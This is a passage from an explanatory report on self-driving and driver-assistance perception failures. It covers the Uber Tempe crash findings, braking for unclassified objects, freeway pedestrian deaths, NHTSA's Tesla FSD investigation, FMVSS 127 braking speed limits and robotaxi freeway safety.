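Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that this version correctly classified Herzberg at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Poor sensor data therefore does not explain the original misclassification. Uber had made several changes to the software by then, so the test does not show which of them corrected the classification.

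### Why nothing stopped the car in time

Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. In an emergency, the software used that second to check the hazard and look for another path, while the safety driver had a chance to take over. The software did not alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

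Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s³, so the car needed more than a second to reach its maximum allowed deceleration. A rough calculation suggests that braking within these limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have lowered the impact speed from 63 to about 50 km/h. Uber's later limit of 20 m/s³ would have lowered it to about 35 km/h.

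The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off in self-driving mode. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. Braking began 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. The braking prevented the collision in 17 cases and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, supported the result. A standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

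The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up with about 1 second left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely checked the video from the camera facing the driver.

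The Board named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs also contributed, according to the Board. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the known limits of its software, including the failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path.

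An attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash despite the car's bad predictions, and Volvo's braking system might have prevented it even with an inattentive driver. A correct prediction 3.9 seconds before impact would have left the car time to stop without help from the driver or Volvo's system.

### What Uber changed and what the Board recommended

Uber stopped its tests on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 40 km/h. By then, its software kept an object's history when it reclassified the object and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Each car again had two operators, and a camera system alerted the driver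 and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal system for managing safety risks. It asked NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to require safety reports from companies testing self-driving cars and to evaluate them. It also asked Arizona to require applications for such tests and have experts review them, and asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* marks the recommendations to Uber and the association as closed, but not those to NHTSA and Arizona.

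### Braking for an object of uncertain class

A more general remedy is to design the software to respond to an object without needing a settled class. The tracker keeps one history for each physical object, even if its label changes from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle". The prediction module uses that history to estimate where the object is going, and the class only adjusts the estimate. If the predicted path crosses the car's, the planner slows the car whether or not the software has identified the object.

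Aurora, a self-driving truck developer that now owns Uber's former unit, uses a version of this approach. Aurora (2021) describes software that tags unexplained sensor data as generic objects, tracks those that move and predicts their paths without knowing what they are. *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (Aurora, 2026) describes a separate layer that gives each unknown object an "avoidance score" based on its size, likely material and movement. On a highway near El Paso, this layer gave a burnt trailer a high score, and the truck drove around it. A soft object such as a tumbleweed gets a low score, so the truck can run over it instead of braking hard. Aurora does not report how often this layer misses objects or raises false alarms.

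Keeping the history can also cause errors. Suppose a person steps out from behind a parked car and the tracker mistakes the two for one object. If their positions are 2 metres apart and the measurements are 0.1 seconds apart, the calculated speed is 20 metres per second, and the self-driving car may brake for a movement that never happened. Resetting the history would avoid this error but, as in Tempe, could erase the record of a real movement. A better rule would test whether the new position fits the old track instead of whether the label has changed.

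Tracks can also disappear for other reasons. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the robotaxi company Zoox describes a rare case in which its vehicle could start moving again while no longer detecting a person lying right beside it.

Braking for uncertain objects will produce more false alarms, and hard braking can cause injuries. Aurora gives the example of a vehicle that stops suddenly because it mistakes a cloud of exhaust for an obstacle. NHTSA counted 7,632 hard-braking events involving Cruise robotaxis, according to *Cruise Driverless Car Recall Closes Sudden Braking Investigation*. The braking contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured vulnerable road users, a group that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. NHTSA counted events by how sharply the cars slowed, so some of the braking may have been justified. Cruise recalled all 1,194 of its robotaxis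 to update their software, according to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*.

NHTSA also linked unnecessary hard braking by Zoox vehicles to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. In one case that Zoox reported to NHTSA, a motorcycle ran into the back of a test vehicle that had braked because its software wrongly predicted a collision. Braking for a possible pedestrian ahead can therefore endanger a cyclist or motorcyclist behind. But these cases do not measure the harm from braking for objects of uncertain class, because other errors can also cause needless braking. In its recall filing with NHTSA, Cruise listed wrong predictions about road users close behind its cars as one cause of such braking.

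Early, gentle braking reduces this danger by giving the driver behind more time to react. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the one-second delay, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h, so this is weak evidence for a car at 72 km/h and even weaker for one at highway speed.

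## People on foot on freeways

Drivers in the United States killed 7,080 pedestrians in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026). About one in six died on an interstate or another freeway. Pedestrians are generally prohibited on these roads, so they can be rare in freeway driving data.

### Pedestrian deaths by type of road

*Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) breaks down federal records of pedestrian deaths by type of road. The report was written for the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices. The table covers the 6,990 deaths for which the road type is known. Arterials are main roads with driveways and ordinary intersections, and collectors link them to local streets.

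| Type of road | Pedestrian deaths, 2024 | Share | After dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal arterial | 2,651 | 37.9% | 81.9% |
| Minor arterial | 1,756 | 25.1% | 74.8% |
| Interstate | 849 | 12.1% | 82.9% |
| Collector | 815 | 11.7% | 69.4% |
| Local street | 606 | 8.7% | 55.0% |
| Other freeway or expressway | 313 | 4.5% | 81.8% |

Interstates and other freeways account for 1,162 pedestrian deaths, or 16.6% of the total. *Fatality Facts 2024 Pedestrians* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives almost the same number, 1,160. More pedestrians died on interstates alone than on local streets.

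By comparison, only 7 of the 2,395 pedestrians in the SODA10M training images (0.3%) were on highways. The comparison is loose because those images come from Chinese taxis and the share in the test images is much higher, at about 10%.

The difference matters when testing a detector. Suppose a detector finds 95% of pedestrians in cities but only 60% on freeways. On a test set with the same mix of city and freeway pedestrians as the SODA10M training images, it would find 94.9% overall. If freeways were instead weighted by their share of US pedestrian deaths, the figure would be 89.2%.

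These deaths show how much harm a perception failure could cause on a freeway, but they are not evidence that perception software fails there, because humans were driving in nearly all of the crashes. Jackson and colleagues report that 56.7% of crashes involving a pedestrian crossing an expressway were fatal, compared with 10.1% of all pedestrian crashes in 2024. Speed is the likely reason, even when it is legal. Police reported speeding in only 7.6% of the interstate deaths and 4.6% of those on other freeways.

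### Who is on foot on a freeway

NHTSA counts anyone on foot, sitting or lying down as a pedestrian, so a driver who steps out of a broken-down car becomes one. Jackson and colleagues name stranded motorists, construction workers, first responders and tow truck drivers as victims on freeways, but do not say how many of each. They do not mention people crossing the road, who are probably the largest group.

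The best national figures on the circumstances of these deaths are for 2015 to 2017, the years covered by *Fatal pedestrian crashes on interstates and other freeways in the United States* (Wang and Cicchino, 2020). In those three years, 2,518 pedestrians died on freeways, 42% of them while trying to cross, according to Streetsblog USA's *Pedestrians Deaths on Freeways Is on the Rise* (2019). Cicchino told Streetsblog that some of these people may have had no better way to get where they were going, since most of the places had no overpass nearby.

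Jackson and colleagues' more recent figures are consistent with that share. They imply that about 2,360 people died crossing expressways over five or six years (the text and chart give different periods), or roughly 390 to 470 a year. That would be between a third and two fifths of the freeway deaths in 2024.

Pedestrian deaths have also grown faster on freeways than on other roads. The 2024 freeway total was 38% higher than the 2015 to 2017 average of 839 a year. Pedestrian deaths on all roads rose by 20% over the same period.

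Stranded drivers are a smaller but substantial group. *Pedestrian Fatal Crashes on Freeways in Texas*, a study of police reports, found that a quarter of the fatal crashes involved people who had left their vehicle after a crash or a stall. Eighty percent of the crashes happened after dark, and almost half of those were in unlit places.

Perception software could raise its estimate of the chance of a pedestrian whenever it detects a stopped car on the shoulder, because someone may be standing nearby. It would have no such cue for a person crossing an unlit freeway. But these crossings may be concentrated near particular shops or housing, so a developer could also use a map of past crashes to set a higher prior on those stretches.

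### The Interstate 17 crash and the federal investigation

In November 2023, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD) struck and killed Johna Story, 71, on Interstate 17 in Arizona. She had gotten out of a car to help direct traffic after an earlier crash, and there was sun glare at the time. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, and the driver must supervise it.

The federal investigation concerns how FSD performs when visibility is poor. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, then introduced software that is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the camera images and warn the driver. Tesla submitted its report of the Arizona crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after Story's death, and began developing an update to this software the next day.

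On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million Teslas after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. It had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time it closed that stage on 18 March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) explains that the agency continued its investigation because, in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, an update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

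The agency then opened an engineering analysis, which it must do before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, as Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports.

The latest public step appears to be 24 requests for information that NHTSA sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026. Tesla had until 12 August to reply or face fines of up to $27,874 a day, according to 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting. One request concerns an internal Tesla document about the value of radar. NHTSA thinks the document may show what the company knew about the limits of cameras. The inquiry also covers a 2024 change that turned FSD's warning of degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its sound. The analysis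 does not appear to have led to a recall or final finding by early December 2026.

### Glare or a learned expectation

No published finding attributes Story's death to a learned expectation that freeways have no pedestrians. NHTSA's stated concern is reduced visibility, and the agency does not discuss in its closing summary how often people on freeways appeared in Tesla's training data.

While reviewing Tesla's responses, NHTSA found additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Vehicles are the most common objects on a freeway, so a low prior for pedestrians cannot explain these failures, although glare can. FSD could still have missed a person in a different crash for another reason.

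Under Bayes' rule, the two causes can also combine. Glare weakens the visual evidence on any road, while a learned expectation lowers the prior odds only on freeways. Suppose a clear view favours "pedestrian" over "background" by a million to one, and glare cuts this to 100 to one. Suppose also that the prior odds are 1 to 100 in the city. One model uses the same odds on freeways, and another has learned to use 1 to 10,000 there. These numbers are invented, but they give the pattern to look for:

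| Scene | Same prior on both roads | Lower prior on freeways |
|---|---|---|
| City, clear | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| City, glare | 50% | 50% |
| Freeway, clear | 99.99% | 99% |
| Freeway, glare | 50% | 1% |

The second model does well on a clear freeway and gives an uncertain answer in city glare. It gives almost no weight to the possibility of a person only when there is glare on a freeway. Investigators therefore cannot identify the cause from a single crash in those conditions, even if they know that the software missed the person.

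Investigators could separate the effects of glare and the freeway surroundings by replaying the crash. They would need the original camera images, the version of FSD running in the car, and its record of detected objects, including any that scored too low to keep. They could then edit the images to remove the glare, to put her at the same size on a city street, or both, with similar editing in every version. If the software missed her in glare on both roads and found her in clear light on both, glare would be enough to explain the miss. If it missed her in glare on the freeway but not on the city street, the surroundings would matter too.

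If the replay suggested that the surroundings contributed to the error, investigators would still have to determine whether the model had learned a low prior for people on freeways or the person's appearance was unfamiliar. A person directing traffic in the road may stand and gesture in ways that are rare in the training data. Tesla could help settle this with the retraining test described earlier, adding freeway images without people and leaving the examples of people unchanged.

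The stopped vehicles at the scene would provide another check. If the software detected vehicles that were as small and faint in the images as Story was, that would rule out a complete loss of vision. If it missed them too, it would have missed a sign that people might be on foot nearby.

In Tempe, Uber's car detected Elaine Herzberg but predicted the wrong path for her. Investigators would therefore need to check whether FSD detected Story in time but failed to brake or steer. If the software keeps no separate list of pedestrians, they could compare the paths it plans with and without Story in the images.

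### The speed limits in the US braking standard

US rules for automatic emergency braking treat a stopped car and a person on a freeway differently. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) applies to new passenger cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, summarise its main requirements:

| Requirement | Vehicle ahead | Pedestrian |
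|---|---|---|
| Brakes must engage automatically | Up to 90 mph (145 km/h) | Up to 45 mph (72 km/h) |
| Car must avoid contact with a vehicle ahead | Up to 62 mph (100 km/h) | – |

Cars must also detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and avoid hitting them in a series of tests. Above 45 mph, carmakers may build systems that brake for pedestrians, but the standard does not require it. A car approaching a crash scene at 65 mph would have to brake for a stopped vehicle in its lane but not for someone directing traffic in front of it.

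Many freeway deaths involve speeds outside the pedestrian range. IIHS's *Land use plays a role in pedestrian freeway fatalities* reports that more than half of the fatal crashes in the 2015 to 2017 data happened where the speed limit was at least 65 mph. Some of those cars will have been going below the limit, for example in a queue, so the exact share of deaths outside the range is unknown.

A car travelling faster must also detect a person from further away. Braking firmly at 7 m/s², a car needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 mph and 60 metres from 65 mph. If both cars began braking 40 metres from a person, the slower one would stop 11 metres short, while the faster one would hit the person at about 38 mph (61 km/h). The detector tested on Waymo's data in 2019 scored far lower for pedestrians beyond 50 metres than for those within 30.

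A needless stop is more dangerous at high speed, which may be one argument for a lower limit. But that danger justifies only requiring stronger evidence before the car brakes hard, not ignoring a person on a freeway.

The standard does not yet bind new cars. It follows a 2021 law that required the transport department to mandate collision warnings and automatic braking, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024 and gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply. A trade group challenged the rule in court in January 2025, but the case has been on hold since the following month.

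On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The change is still only a proposal, although NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents it as an extension. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is published in the Federal Register. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, current systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA has also asked for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking.

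The proposal does not appear to close the gap for pedestrians. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports the same limits of 90 and 45 mph. He also quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary, and finds it odd that the department is speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars that depend on automatic braking.

IIHS found that cars with pedestrian braking had a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but that average covers all types of road, so it does not establish a benefit on freeways. Track tests might also fail to reveal whether a model has learned to expect few pedestrians on freeways, because the model might not recognise the track as a freeway. A system could detect every dummy on a dark track and still be less likely to detect the same figure beside a crash barrier and four lanes of traffic.

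### Robotaxis on freeways

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so the safety of people on foot on freeways depends on whether its software can find and avoid them at full speed. Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in November 2025, in the Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco Bay areas. Its cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. Lidar and radar don't depend on sunlight, so low sun is less likely to hide a person from all the sensors. But a model that combines the sensors can still learn from freeway data that people on foot are rare there, so more sensors would not by themselves remove that expectation.

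Waymo does not appear to have published detection results for people on foot on freeways, and it has so far driven too few miles to show whether its cars kill fewer of them than human drivers do. Americans drove about 3,286 billion miles in 2024. If a third of those miles were on freeways, human drivers killed about 1.1 pedestrians per billion freeway miles. Waymo announced in 2026 that it had driven 200 million driverless miles, many of them in cities. Even if all of them had been on freeways, human drivers would be expected to kill only 0.2 pedestrians over that distance. A fleet would need to drive about 2.8 billion freeway miles without a pedestrian death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the human one.

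Encounters with people on foot are much more frequent than deaths, so a company could collect enough data to judge its software sooner. It could record how far away the software first detected each person on a freeway, and whether that left enough room to stop or change lanes. It should report separate results for people beside stopped vehicles, roadside workers and people crossing, because a good average could come mostly from workers in reflective vests. Closed-course tests and simulation could cover the rarest cases, such as a person crossing an unlit freeway at night, though a simulated person may be easier to detect than a real one.
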